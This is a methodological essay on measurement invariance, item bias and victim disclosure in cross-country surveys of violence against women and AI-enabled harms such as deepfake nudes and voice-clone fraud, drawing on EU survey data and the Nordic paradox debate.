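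Analysts often decide which restrictions to lift using modification indices, which estimate how much lifting each restriction would reduce the chi-square statistic. The food literacy study lifted the restriction on a weight if its modification index was above 10 and the weight differed by more than 0.10 between the groups. In the deepfake example, an analyst would let the baseline of the sleep question differ and estimate the gap in distress from the other two questions, which would correctly give zero.

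Item-by-item searches become unmanageable with many countries. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs for every item, and Muthén and Asparouhov warn that such searches may lead to the wrong model. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, says that the usual limit of 0.01 on the change in CFI may be too strict for large numbers of groups.

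Asparouhov and Muthén's alignment method avoids the search. It starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own weights and baselines, then chooses a latent average and variance for each country that make the weights and baselines as similar as possible without worsening the fit. Each remaining difference between a pair of countries adds a penalty of roughly its square root. One difference of 0.4 therefore adds about 0.63, while four differences of 0.1 add about 1.26 in total. As a result, the method tends to produce a few large differences and many items that nearly match.

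Muthén and Asparouhov applied alignment to the civic knowledge test, adding data from a second survey of the same 14 countries in 2009. The equal-weights and equal-thresholds models had both failed the chi-square test. After alignment, 33 per cent of the thresholds and 11 per cent of the weights still differed significantly from the rest. The average of the two figures, 22 per cent, is within their rule of thumb that results are trustworthy up to about 25 per cent. Simulations based on these data also supported their use of the country averages.

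Leitgöb and colleagues say that at most 20 per cent of the weights and baselines should differ, but report that alignment can work even when half of them do. They think success depends less on the percentage than on whether the true pattern of differences is also the simplest one. If most items share the same bias, alignment will classify the biased items as sound and the sound ones as biased.

A Bayesian alternative allows every weight and baseline to differ slightly between countries. An analyst might expect the differences to follow a normal distribution around zero with a variance of 0.01, which puts about 95 per cent of them within 0.2 of zero. This approach suits many small differences that cancel out, but Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when the differences are large or all in the same direction. Researchers can also limit the comparison to a set of countries where invariance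 holds. Some argue that comparisons don't need to pass these tests.

### Differential item functioning and anchor items

Psychologists who study ability tests approach the same problem through item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of an answer from the respondent's level and the item's properties. In one common version,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(η − b)))

where a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the probability of a yes rises with the latent level, and b is its difficulty, the level at which half of people say yes. Muthén and Asparouhov give the link with factor analysis: a = λ and b = τ/λ. The discrimination is therefore the item's weight. In the yes/no example, the thresholds of 2.0 and 1.6 become difficulties of 2.5 and 2.0, half a unit apart.

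In this model, differential item functioning (DIF), or item bias, means that an item's difficulty or discrimination differs between groups. If only the difficulty differs, one group is more likely to say yes at every latent level, which psychologists call uniform DIF. In factor analysis, this is a failure of scalar invariance. If the discrimination differs, the gap between groups changes with the latent level, and metric invariance fails too.

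To find DIF, researchers must match people on the latent variable. A simple method groups victims from both countries by total score and compares the two countries' odds of answering yes to a given question within each score group. But the total may include biased items, so the matching can be wrong. IRT models instead match people on an estimated latent level. This requires anchor items, which researchers assume work identically in all countries, to put everyone on one scale.

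Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example of a badly chosen anchor. Three of five items work identically in two groups. The other two get more yes answers in the second group than they should, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale that IRT uses. A researcher picks the fifth item, the more biased of the two, as the anchor.

| Item | True bias | Apparent bias with item 5 as anchor |
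|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The three unbiased items now look biased, the fifth looks unbiased, and the second group's latent average is estimated 0.8 too high. Both versions fit the data equally well, so we can't tell from the responses which is right.

Some methods don't require choosing an anchor. One picks the version with the smallest total absolute bias, which here amounts to assuming that the median item is sound. This gives the right answer in this example because three of the five items are sound. But if only two items were sound and the other three each had a bias of 0.6, the true biases would total 1.8, while a version that treated the two sound items as biased would total 1.2. The method would pick that second version and put the group's average 0.6 too high. Wallin and Huang list the case where DIF is widespread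 or mostly in one direction as an unsolved problem.

Even when a test correctly detects DIF, researchers need other evidence, such as cognitive interviews about the translation, to find its cause. They also have to decide what to do with the item, since dropping it removes its bias but may leave out part of what the scale should cover. Biases in different items can cancel out in the total score if they run in opposite directions, and even small ones add up if they run in the same direction.

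### When every item shares the same bias

The tests compare items with one another, so they can't detect a bias that affects all the items in proportion to their weights. Suppose that in country B every item's baseline is higher by its weight times the same constant, c. The answer to any item is then

x = τ + λc + λη + ε = τ + λ(η + c) + ε

The right-hand side is the answer that someone whose latent level is higher by c would give to an unbiased item. If this holds for every item, the biased questionnaire produces the same distribution of answers as an unbiased one in a country where everyone's level is higher by c. An invariance test uses only the answers, so it is equally likely to pass in both cases at any sample size. The argument also works for yes/no questions if every threshold is lower by λc.

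In the deepfake example, suppose that all three questions have weights of 0.8 and that all three baselines are 0.4 points higher in B, not just the one for sleep. The scalar model passes because it can reproduce the six averages exactly with a gap of 0.5 units in distress. If victims in B were 0.5 units less distressed than those in A, the two countries would get the same average scores and the model would still pass.

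Real biases may not be exactly proportional to the weights. For example, embarrassment might lower every answer by about the same number of points. Such a bias can still be hard to detect. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and every baseline in B is 0.4 points lower. The gap that best fits the averages is −0.48 units, and the model's predicted differences between the countries are then wrong by only 0.11, 0.02 and 0.08 points. A very large sample might reveal these errors, but an analyst who found them would probably conclude that one or two items had a slight problem, when nearly all of the apparent gap was due to bias.

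Differences in disclosure can work in the same way. Suppose interviewers measure how controlling partners are by asking women whether a partner has tracked their phone, read their messages, or threatened to share a fake nude picture of them. Women in country A mention every act that happened, but in country B fear halves the chance that a woman mentions any given act. Because each act is rare, the odds of a yes are almost the same as its probability, so halving the probability lowers the log-odds by about 0.69. If the items have similar weights, this is almost exactly a shift shared by all of them. The model's estimates will then show less controlling partners in B, and the test will probably pass.

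Evidence about such a bias has to come from outside the questionnaire. Researchers might use records of known cases, or randomly vary how people are interviewed, as Statistics Netherlands did when it measured the effect of survey mode on reported crime.

### Single questions and lists of harms

These methods don't work for a single yes/no question, such as whether someone has used AI to turn a picture of the respondent into a sexual image. The question gives one rate per country, and without other items to compare it with, a higher rate could equally mean more harm or a lower threshold for answering yes. Most published prevalence figures for AI-enabled harm rest on questions like this, so they cannot have passed an invariance test.

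Asking about the same event in several ways would help researchers detect wording that works differently in one language, but it would not help them identify victims who answer no to every version.

The factor model may not suit surveys that ask about many harms. The model is reflective, which means that the latent variable causes the answers. For example, distress causes both sleeplessness and shame, so the answers go together, and dropping one question makes the scale somewhat less precise without changing what it measures. But a count of different victimisations may be a formative index, in which the items make up the total. Losing money to a voice clone and appearing in a fake nude are both AI-enabled harms, but they don't need to share a cause in the victim or occur together, and dropping one changes what the index means.

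Applying a factor model to such an index can produce false alarms. Suppose that in each of two countries 5 per cent of people suffer voice-clone fraud, 5 per cent appear in fake nudes, and everybody reports both accurately. In the first country, different criminals commit the two offences, and victims of one are no more likely than anyone else to suffer the other. In the second, gangs often commit both against the same people, so half the victims of each harm also suffer the other. The correlation between the two answers is zero in the first country and about 0.47 in the second. With a few more harms in the index, a factor model would estimate very different weights for the two countries and reject invariance, although every rate is accurate and comparable. The share of people who suffered at least one of the two harms does differ, at about 9.8 per cent in the first country and 7.5 per cent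 in the second.

In some cases either view is reasonable. Tracking a woman's phone, reading her messages and threatening to share pictures of her may all come from one controlling partner, so a latent variable makes more sense there than for a list of unrelated crimes. Poverty can also be seen either way. *Does measurement invariance hold for the official Mexican multidimensional poverty measure?* used alignment, which treats poverty as a latent variable behind a set of deprivations, to compare the measure across Mexico's states. Someone who thinks poverty consists of those deprivations would not accept that test.

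For a formative index, researchers have to check translation, disclosure and mode effects separately for each harm, and combine the harms by the same rule in every country.

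## Whether victims recognise and report harm at the same rate

Translation checks and invariance tests cannot detect victims who answer no to every survey question, and one country may have many more such victims than another.

### From event to statistic

Suppose a woman's former partner makes a fake nude of her and posts it in a group chat. She will appear in a national statistic only if she knows the picture exists, the survey team reaches her, she agrees to take part, she thinks the survey question covers what happened, and she answers yes.

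The shares of victims who remain after each step multiply. Suppose that in country A 60 per cent of such women have found out about the picture, 90 per cent of those think the question covers it, and 70 per cent of those are willing to say so. About 38 per cent of the victims in the sample will then say yes (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7). In country B the other two shares are the same, but friends usually warn victims, so 90 per cent have found out. About 57 per cent will then say yes, which makes B's rate 50 per cent higher than A's for the same amount of abuse. A low disclosure rate may therefore mean that fewer victims know about the picture, rather than that more of them are ashamed or afraid.

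The disclosure rate accounts for all of these losses except those from victims the survey never reaches. If victims are less likely than other people to take part, the sample contains too few of them, and better questions won't correct this.

Some people also say yes when nothing of the kind happened to them in the period. They may misread the question, tick the wrong box, or remember an older event as a recent one. If f is the share of non-victims who do this, p the true prevalence among the people surveyed and s the disclosure rate, then

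observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose that in each of two countries, 0.5 per cent of people who were not harmed say that they were. In the first country, 4 per cent of people are victims and 80 per cent of them report it. The observed rate is about 3.7 per cent, of which 3.2 points come from victims and 0.5 from everybody else. In the second, 6 per cent are victims but only 40 per cent of them report it, so the observed rate is about 2.9 per cent, lower than in the first country even though more people were harmed.

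False positives make little difference in that example, but they can outnumber true reports when a harm is rare, because almost everyone in the sample is a non-victim who could give one. If 0.5 per cent of people are victims, 80 per cent of them say so and f is 1.5 per cent, the observed rate is 1.9 per cent, and about four-fifths of the people counted are not victims. If the harm then doubles to 1 per cent, the observed rate rises only to 2.3 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. So even when the disclosure rate is steady, the observed ratio between two periods is right only if false positives are negligible.

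An f of 1.5 per cent is plausible for surveys that recruit volunteers online. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in 2024 that 12 per cent of adults under 30 in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Researchers who knew s and f could work backwards to the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Researchers usually have to guess what share of victims disclose harm and what share of non-victims wrongly report it. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the European Institute for Gender Equality asked about intimate images in eight countries for their *EU Gender-based Violence Survey* (2026). In response, 1.1 per cent of women said that somebody had shared, or threatened to share, intimate photos or videos of them, "real or manipulated", in a way meant to cause harm. If 40 per cent of victims disclosed this and no non-victims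 reported it, the true rate was 2.75 per cent. If 80 per cent of victims disclosed it and 0.5 per cent of non-victims wrongly reported it, the true rate was about 0.75 per cent. The share of non-victims who wrongly reported it can't be much above 1.1 per cent, because false answers alone would then have produced a higher figure. The survey team also asked women to focus on experiences they hadn't mentioned earlier in the interview, so the figure isn't a full count.

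### Violence against women in the European Union

That question was part of the EU survey, which covers 114,023 women aged 18 to 74 in all 27 member states. Across the EU, 30.7 per cent of women said they had experienced physical violence, including threats, or sexual violence since the age of 15. The rate was 57.1 per cent in Finland, 52.5 per cent in Sweden and 49.1 per cent in Hungary, but 16.7 per cent in Poland and 11.9 per cent in Bulgaria.

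According to Eurostat's *EU gender-based violence survey* (2024), work on the survey began in 2016. Researchers pretested the questionnaire in eight countries in 2017–18 and piloted it in 14 countries in 2018–19. The main fieldwork ran from September 2020 to March 2024. The questions described specific acts, such as a partner slapping the woman or forcing her to have sex. Several still required her to judge whether the act hurt or frightened her, or felt degrading.

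The interview method varied much more than the questions did. FRA and EIGE explain that national statistical offices chose the method they thought best, and that the pandemic forced some to change their plans. Malta interviewed only by telephone and Slovakia only in person, while many countries mixed two or three methods. Samples ranged from 994 women in Ireland to 12,740 in Denmark. Italy did not run the survey, so Eurostat filled the gap mainly with an Italian survey from 2014, reasoning that lifetime prevalence should not change much over time.

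Only Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden surveyed women entirely online, and all five are among the seven countries with the highest rates. Some of this may be an effect of the survey mode, since people in the Dutch crime experiment reported more when surveyed online. But survey mode can't fully explain the high rates in the three Nordic countries, which already had high rates of partner violence in FRA's earlier survey in 2012, conducted entirely face to face.

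FRA and EIGE compare the two surveys using physical acts described in broadly similar ways in both. The figures below are the share of women who had ever experienced such an act from a partner, among all women who had ever had a partner.

| Country | 2012 survey | 2021 wave | How women answered in the 2021 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 24.7% | 9.0% | Face to face or online |
| Latvia | 33.2% | 15.3% | Online or telephone |
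| Hungary | 23.8% | 39.3% | Face to face, with a self-completed part |
| Cyprus | 14.6% | 27.8% | Face to face, with a self-completed part |
| Spain | 12.4% | 12.8% | Face to face or online |
| Sweden | 27.6% | 26.0% | Online |
| Finland | 30.6% | 32.5% | Online |

Lifetime rates can't fall quickly, because a woman whose partner hit her before 2012 should still be counted in 2021. If five-sixths of the Bulgarian women in the later age range were already adults in 2012, and a quarter of those had experienced this violence by then, the later rate should be at least 20 per cent, unless a great many victims had emigrated. It was 9 per cent, so most of the fall must come from how the two surveys measured the violence.

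A change in wording might explain some of the falls. In 2012 interviewers asked whether a partner had pushed or shoved the woman. In the later survey they asked whether he had done so on purpose in a way that hurt or frightened her. But the narrower question would lower the rate everywhere, and Hungary's rose by almost two-thirds. Across the 25 countries with both figures, the correlation between the two sets of rates is only about 0.38.

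Differences by age also suggest that disclosure varies. In the later survey, 35 per cent of women aged 18 to 29 reported violence by any perpetrator, compared with 24 per cent of those aged 65 to 74, although the older women had had about 45 more years in which to experience it. In Bulgaria, 30 per cent of the youngest women who had worked reported unwanted sexual behaviour at work, compared with 5.5 per cent of the oldest. Younger women may face more of it, but Eurostat suggests that where such behaviour was once normal, older women do not regard it as harassment.

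Eurostat describes the rates as only a close proxy for real prevalence, and says they depend mostly on whether respondents are willing to disclose violence. It adds that comparisons between countries have to take account of culture, tolerance of violence and trust in institutions. FRA and EIGE, however, write that the survey's design ensured comparability among member states. The evidence fits Eurostat's caution better than it fits that claim.

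### The Nordic paradox

Denmark, Finland and Sweden score high on measures of gender equality, yet surveys there find high rates of violence against women. In 2016 the researchers Enrique Gracia and Juan Merlo called this the Nordic paradox. If equality protects women, the rates should be low. Either it doesn't protect them in the expected way, or women in more equal countries are more likely to recognise violence and talk about it.

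Gracia, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of intimate partner violence against women in Sweden and Spain*, tried to settle this with FRA's 2012 data on 1,483 Swedish and 1,447 Spanish women. In Sweden 27.9 per cent reported physical violence by a partner and 10.9 per cent sexual violence, compared with 12.4 and 4.3 per cent in Spain. From a list of ten physical and four sexual acts, the researchers dropped two (burning, and stabbing or shooting) because almost nobody reported them. They treated the remaining 12 items as measures of two latent variables, physical and sexual violence.

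Gracia and colleagues found differential item functioning in only one item, about throwing a hard object, and the effect was negligible. The CFI stayed at 0.996 when they made the weights equal and fell to 0.992 when they made the thresholds equal as well, while the RMSEA rose from 0.033 to 0.042. Both changes are within the usual limits. The researchers concluded that the Swedish rates reflect real differences in violence, not measurement bias.

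The test does not fully support the conclusion, because it can miss a bias that all the items share. Ten of the 12 acts were between 1.8 and 2.2 times as common in the Swedish answers as in the Spanish ones. This could mean that violence was twice as common in Sweden, or that it was equally common in both countries and Spanish women disclosed each act half as often. For pushing and shoving, the reported rate was 19.8 per cent in Sweden and 9.95 per cent in Spain. If 80 per cent of the women affected in Sweden and 40 per cent of those in Spain disclosed it, the true rate would be about 25 per cent in both.

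Two acts are exceptions to the usual twofold gap. Swedish women were 3.6 times as likely as Spanish women to report sexual activity that they did not want or were unable to refuse, which leaves more to the woman's judgment than a slap does. They were only 1.2 times as likely to report that a partner had tried to suffocate or strangle them, which is hard to mistake for something milder. But only about 46 Swedish and 36 Spanish women reported strangling, and the gap was still about twofold for another very grave act, beating the woman's head against something.

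The later EU survey supports the idea that women's judgment of what happened affects measured rates of sexual violence. Women in Sweden were 2.3 times as likely as women in Spain to say they had experienced rape with force or threats (9.8 against 4.2 per cent), and 3.3 times as likely to say they had experienced rape under coercion or when they could not refuse (21.1 against 6.3 per cent). FRA and EIGE suggest that such patterns may partly reflect how women perceive situations in which nobody confirmed their consent.

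Gracia and colleagues also published data that bear on whether women stay silent in front of an interviewer, although they used them for another purpose. At the end of the 2012 interviews, women confidentially filled in two yes-or-no questions about whether a partner had been physically or sexually violent towards them. For physical violence, 23.6 per cent in Sweden and 9.7 per cent in Spain said yes, so privacy did not narrow the gap. For sexual violence, 6.0 and 4.2 per cent said yes. This gap was much smaller than in the interviews because the Swedish rate fell, not because more Spanish women reported violence.

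This evidence is useful but imperfect. The confidential questions used the label "violent" instead of describing acts, so they differed from the interview questions in wording as well as privacy. About a quarter of the Swedish women also left them blank, compared with 2 per cent of the Spanish women. Still, if many Spanish women had been hiding physical violence only from the interviewer, their confidential rate should have been closer to the Swedish one.

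Gracia and colleagues report a 96.1 per cent probability that a randomly chosen Swedish woman would score higher on sexual violence than a randomly chosen Spanish woman. Yet in about 85 per cent of such pairs, neither woman reported any of the four sexual acts. The probability refers to estimated latent scores, which can differ between two women who gave identical answers in different countries, so it doesn't mean that nearly every Swedish woman has experienced more sexual violence.

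Martín-Fernández, Gracia and Lila (2019), in *Psychological intimate partner violence against women in the European Union*, extended the approach to 37,724 women in all 28 countries of the 2012 survey. They used 13 items on psychological violence, such as a partner belittling the woman, restricting her contact with friends or forbidding her to work. They applied the stricter limits of 0.002 for the CFI and 0.007 for the RMSEA, which the study of Sweden and Spain would not have met.

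When Martín-Fernández and colleagues used a single latent variable and made the weights and then the thresholds equal across countries, the CFI fell by no more than 0.002 in total and the RMSEA never rose by more than 0.002. A model that separated emotional abuse from controlling behaviour fitted better before its weights were made equal, but its CFI then fell by 0.004, so they kept the single variable. The finding of invariance therefore depends partly on their choosing the model that passed. They concluded that the countries could be compared, and suggested that concrete descriptions of behaviour are hard to misinterpret. Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Sweden scored highest, and Croatia, Ireland, Slovenia and Spain were among the lowest. Many of the countries in between were too close to separate.

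The country ranking changed between surveys. In 2012, the rate of psychological violence was highest in Latvia, at 60 per cent, and lowest in Ireland, at 31 per cent. In the 2021 wave, which used different questions and survey modes, the rate was 28.8 per cent in Latvia, slightly below the EU average, and 33.2 per cent in Ireland. Scalar invariance within one survey did not ensure that the ranking would hold in the next. Differences in response rates are one possible reason. In 2012 these rates varied from 18.5 per cent in Luxembourg to 84.0 per cent in Hungary, and an invariance test uses only the women who took part.

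FRA and EIGE favour the disclosure explanation of the Nordic paradox. They plotted each country's rate of sexual violence against its score on EIGE's index of gender equality and found two clusters. Higher scores were associated with higher rates among the more equal countries (a correlation of 0.46) and with somewhat lower rates among the less equal ones (−0.25). They read this as a sign that women's willingness or ability to disclose depends on equality. But these are rates of sexual violence reported in the survey, which rise with either more violence or more disclosure, so treating them as disclosure rates assumes the explanation they are meant to support.

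Reported physical violence was about twice as high in Sweden as in Spain in both surveys and in the confidential question, so the gap is probably not an accident of one questionnaire. If the true rates were equal, Spanish women would have to disclose violence at about half the Swedish rate in both surveys, even when asked confidentially. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. For sexual violence, differences in recognition probably explain part of the gap. If the true rates were equal in Finland and Bulgaria, Bulgarian women would have to disclose at about a fifth of the Finnish rate. That is less implausible than it sounds, because Bulgaria's own measured rate of partner violence fell by almost two-thirds between two surveys.

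### Estimating disclosure

The most direct approach is to vary how privately people answer. In six of the eight countries where FRA and EIGE ran the fieldwork, interviewers had women complete the most sensitive questions themselves. Because everyone in those countries answered this way, the data cannot show how much more women disclosed because of the privacy. If researchers randomly assigned half of each national sample to a self-completed form and the other half to an interviewer, the ratio of the two reported rates would show how much interviewers reduce disclosure in each country. The comparison would still miss women who do not disclose harm in either format.

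A list experiment hides each person's answer to the sensitive question. Researchers randomly split the sample and show one half four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other half sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "a partner has hit me in the past year". People say only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first half averages 2.10 and the second 2.16, about 6 per cent of people have had the sensitive experience.

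Cullen (2023), in *Method Matters*, measured partner violence in Rwanda and Nigeria by randomly assigning respondents to an interviewer, a private self-completed form or a list experiment. The list experiment produced rates twice as high as the two direct methods in Rwanda and up to 39 per cent higher in Nigeria. If the list experiment gave the true rates, disclosure under the direct methods was about 50 per cent in Rwanda and as low as 72 per cent in Nigeria. If two countries had equal violence but disclosure rates of 50 and 72 per cent, an ordinary survey would show a rate 44 per cent higher in the second.

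List experiments are much less precise than direct questions. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people in each half has a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people about a harm that affects 5 per cent of them has a margin of about 1 point. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 2 points would require roughly 40,000 people in each country. That sample size rules out list experiments for most AI-enabled harms, though they might work for common scams.

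In a record check, interviewers question people already on record as victims, without telling them about the record, and researchers count how many mention the event. Turner's *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972) did this with people who had reported crimes to the police in California. About 90 per cent of the burglary victims mentioned the crime, but only 48 per cent of the assault victims did. When the offender was a relative, the share was about 22 per cent.

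People in police records have already told somebody, so they may be more open than other victims. According to Eurostat, FRA and EIGE's *One in three women in the EU have experienced violence* (2024), only one victim in eight had reported the violence to the police. A record check based on those who reported would probably overestimate disclosure, and by a larger margin in countries where only the boldest victims report. For voice-clone fraud, banks' refund records might be a better starting point. Records of customers who lost nothing could also help estimate f, which none of the other methods here measures well.

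Anchoring vignettes address a different step, whether people class the same event in the same way. Respondents rate themselves and the invented people in short descriptions. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences between countries in how they rate these people reflect differences in standards. King, Murray and colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), using a question about how much say people had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out a long-ruling party. Once the researchers measured each answer against the respondent's ratings of the vignettes, the order reversed.

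A vignette about fabricated images might describe a woman whose colleague has posted an altered picture of her in underwear. Suppose 90 per cent of respondents in one country and 45 per cent in another say this is a sexual image. If victims judge their own pictures by the same standard, the second country's survey will pick up half as large a share of such cases. The method works only if victims do apply that standard and respondents everywhere understand the vignette in the same way, so the problems of translation remain. It also can't detect a woman who knows that what happened to her counts but answers no when the survey asks about it.

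## Must invariance be shown before countries are compared?

Few surveys include anchoring vignettes or record checks, so researchers who compare countries usually have only the answers and, if the survey asked several questions about the same thing, an invariance test. Many methodologists think researchers should not compare country averages until the scale has passed this test. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues write in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that comparisons of averages are meaningful and unbiased only if the scales demonstrate invariance. Others think this rule does more harm than good. The political scientist Christian Welzel and his co-authors call it "methodological dogmatism", as Bratt (2025) recounts in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*.

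The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. Country scores are comparable only if the items relate to the construct in the same way in every country.
2. An invariance test shows whether they do.
3. Where the test fails, nobody should compare the countries' averages.

### Whether the items must work alike

The first premise rests mostly on arithmetic, since a single unequal baseline can create a gap between the scores of equally distressed victims. People may also understand the construct differently. *Advancing Comparative Research*, an editorial on survey methods, gives the example of happiness, which people in some cultures see as an individual achievement and people in others see as connectedness with other people. If two countries differ in this way, a gap between their happiness scores would be hard to interpret.

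In 2021 Welzel and three co-authors, including Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the World Values Survey, argued that critics had overstated the problem. They would judge a scale by whether countries' scores on it correlate with outside facts that theory links to it. Welzel had made the same point earlier, in a reply that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He complained that scholars who insist on "internal coherence" often reject a scale despite its powerful "external linkages" with the things it should correlate with.

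Welzel and colleagues add that errors in individual answers are mostly random and so cancel out in a national average. Averaging does cancel random errors, but a translation that raises everybody's answer raises the average by the same amount.

Welzel's team also argues that scales of values are formative, so the items need not share a cause. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that the team gave too little theoretical reason for treating values this way. The case for treating a scale as formative is stronger for a list of harms, but each question on the list must still cover the same act in every country.

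A more serious reply, from Meuleman and colleagues, is that checking scores against outside facts already assumes that the scores are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues agree that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but argue that finding the expected associations doesn't exclude bias.

For harm data, the outside facts come from police, hospital, platform or bank records, which are more incomplete in some countries than in others. If 5 per cent of people in each of three countries suffered some form of image-based abuse, but victims in some countries were less willing to tell anybody, the records could show different rates.

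| Country | True rate | Victims who tell the survey | Survey rate | Victims who tell the police | Police rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 4% | 12% | 0.60% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 3% | 9% | 0.45% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2% | 6% | 0.30% |

The survey and police rates are perfectly correlated, so a researcher who checked the survey against the police rates would conclude that the harm is twice as common in A as in C, when it is equally common in both. Other records can be biased in the same way. Platforms learn of most fake images from victims who complain, and banks probably learn of more voice-clone frauds where the law makes them refund customers.

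### Whether a test can tell

Researchers need a way to find faulty items, and expert judgment isn't enough, as the case of the bilingual judges in Kyrgyzstan showed. Meuleman and colleagues also give two examples in which violating the assumptions of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

However, a test can reject sound questions. With large samples, exact tests reject invariance because of differences too small to matter, so a strict requirement rewards researchers for using smaller samples, as Bratt points out. The usual cut-offs for approximate tests are conventions. Bratt tested questions about social and political trust from 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Among the 12 countries that took part in every round, the alignment method repeatedly flagged a few items as working differently, such as the French answers on whether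 people are fair, but it flagged many others only in some rounds. Differences in translation or culture should last longer than that, so some of the flags are probably due to chance.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue in their 2023 rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact that appears when countries' averages differ widely on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose a yes/no question works identically in two countries and follows the logistic formula of item response theory, with a discrimination of 1. Near the point where people have a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, that chance rises by about 25 percentage points per unit of the latent variable. Near the point where they have a 2 per cent chance, it rises by only about 2 points. If typical people in one country are at the first point and typical people in the other are at the second, a factor model that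 treats the answers as ordinary numbers will estimate a much larger weight in the first country and may reject metric invariance, although nothing is wrong with the question.

Meuleman and colleagues answer that factor models for ordered categories deal with this, and they are right about the example, but researchers don't always use those models. In one round, the European Social Survey asked three questions about experiences of age discrimination, and most people reported none, as they would for most AI-enabled harms. Bratt, Seddig, Maskileyson and Davidov (2020) concluded from a simulation that the scores were comparable across all the countries. They treated the lopsided answers as continuous, which made the simulation easier to run but went against statistical advice. Even with the right model, a harm that 2 per cent of people report leaves only 20 cases in a sample of 1,000.

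A test can also pass questions that are not comparable, because a bias shared by all the items can go undetected. This can be shown algebraically, and Bratt found what looks like a real case. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, when interviewers returned. Countries that kept their interviewers saw no such drop. The nine countries were not a random selection, but a real fall in trust limited to those countries and that round seems unlikely.

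Bratt then ran the alignment test on the 23 countries that took part in rounds 9 to 11. By this measure, the scores looked most comparable in round 10, when they were actually least comparable. For social trust, 7.6 per cent of the weights and baselines differed between countries in round 9, 6.9 per cent in round 10 and 11.4 per cent in round 11. For political trust, the figures were 27.1, 18.3 and 23.0 per cent.

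Most published rates of AI-enabled harm come from a single question. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes an invariance test for single questions, based on a model for ordered answers. A question with five ordered answers gives four independent percentages per country. Estimating a country's average and spread uses two of them, which leaves two for checking whether the thresholds between answers match across countries. A yes/no question gives only one percentage, which is needed to estimate the average, so none is left for checking the threshold.

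Requiring researchers to show invariance with a test before they compare countries would make nearly all comparisons of these rates illegitimate. The alternative is to require only that the question work the same way in each country, which researchers can argue from translation records, experiments with survey modes and estimates of disclosure. This second rule is better because even a scale that passes a test may not be comparable.

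### What to do when a test fails

The cautious approach is to avoid comparing country averages and to study associations within countries, which requires only metric invariance (equal weights across countries). *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on support for military uses of AI, mainly analyses such associations. Its scale had metric invariance, with the CFI changing by no more than 0.002. It also reports country averages, but as approximate. Not comparing averages seems a sensible rule for publishers, since newspapers tend to repeat a ranking without its caveats.

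Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), two of the critics Bratt discusses, argue that comparisons can be valid without invariance. They agree that testing for invariance helps researchers understand their data, but argue that such tests can't replace the "difficult non-statistical task" of showing that measurements are equivalent.

The example of deepfake victims' distress shows why. The gap between countries A and B is zero if the analyst drops the question on lost sleep and about 0.17 units if she keeps it. She can't tell from the data which is right. If a loose translation caused the extra reported sleeplessness, she should drop the question. But if victims in B lose more sleep because blackmailers send them threats at night, their sleeplessness is part of their distress, and dropping the question would remove a real difference.

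Partial invariance, the usual compromise, has another weakness when there are many countries. If the sleep question works differently only in Kenya, a comparison of Kenya with Brazil uses two questions and a comparison of Brazil with Mexico uses three. A ranking of all the countries would then mix comparisons of slightly different things. Alignment has a similar problem because it discounts the questions that stand out. Bayesian methods keep every question, but assume that the differences are small and balanced. Three questions are too few to tell which assumption is true.

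Another option is to treat the disagreement between questions as a source of uncertainty. Researchers do this in international school tests and call it linking error. The three questions about distress give gaps of 0.5, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.17, and the standard error of that average, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of three, is also 0.17. The survey therefore provides little evidence that victims in B are more distressed, even before we allow for sampling error. This method is more informative than reporting no figure, but it misses any bias that all the questions share, because a shared bias doesn't make them disagree.

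Correcting for non-invariance often makes little difference to country scores. Bratt compared simple averages of the trust questions with scores from the alignment method, and the two correlated at 0.983 to 0.999 across countries in each round. However, the simple averages gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, and the correlation was only 0.79 for changes in Belgians' political trust over time. The high correlations are also weaker evidence of comparability than they seem, because both methods start from the same answers. Even in round 10, when the survey modes differed, the correlations were 0.995 for social trust and 0.994 for political trust.

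*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, a reanalysis of a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions, had a similar result. Yang and Ma could align only two of the scale's four components, benevolence and openness. Compared with the original ranking, 62 of the 68 places changed position, typically by three ranks and at most by 15. Most of this change came from dropping the other two components, not from the statistical correction. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores for the same six questions, 36 places moved, and the median shift was one rank.

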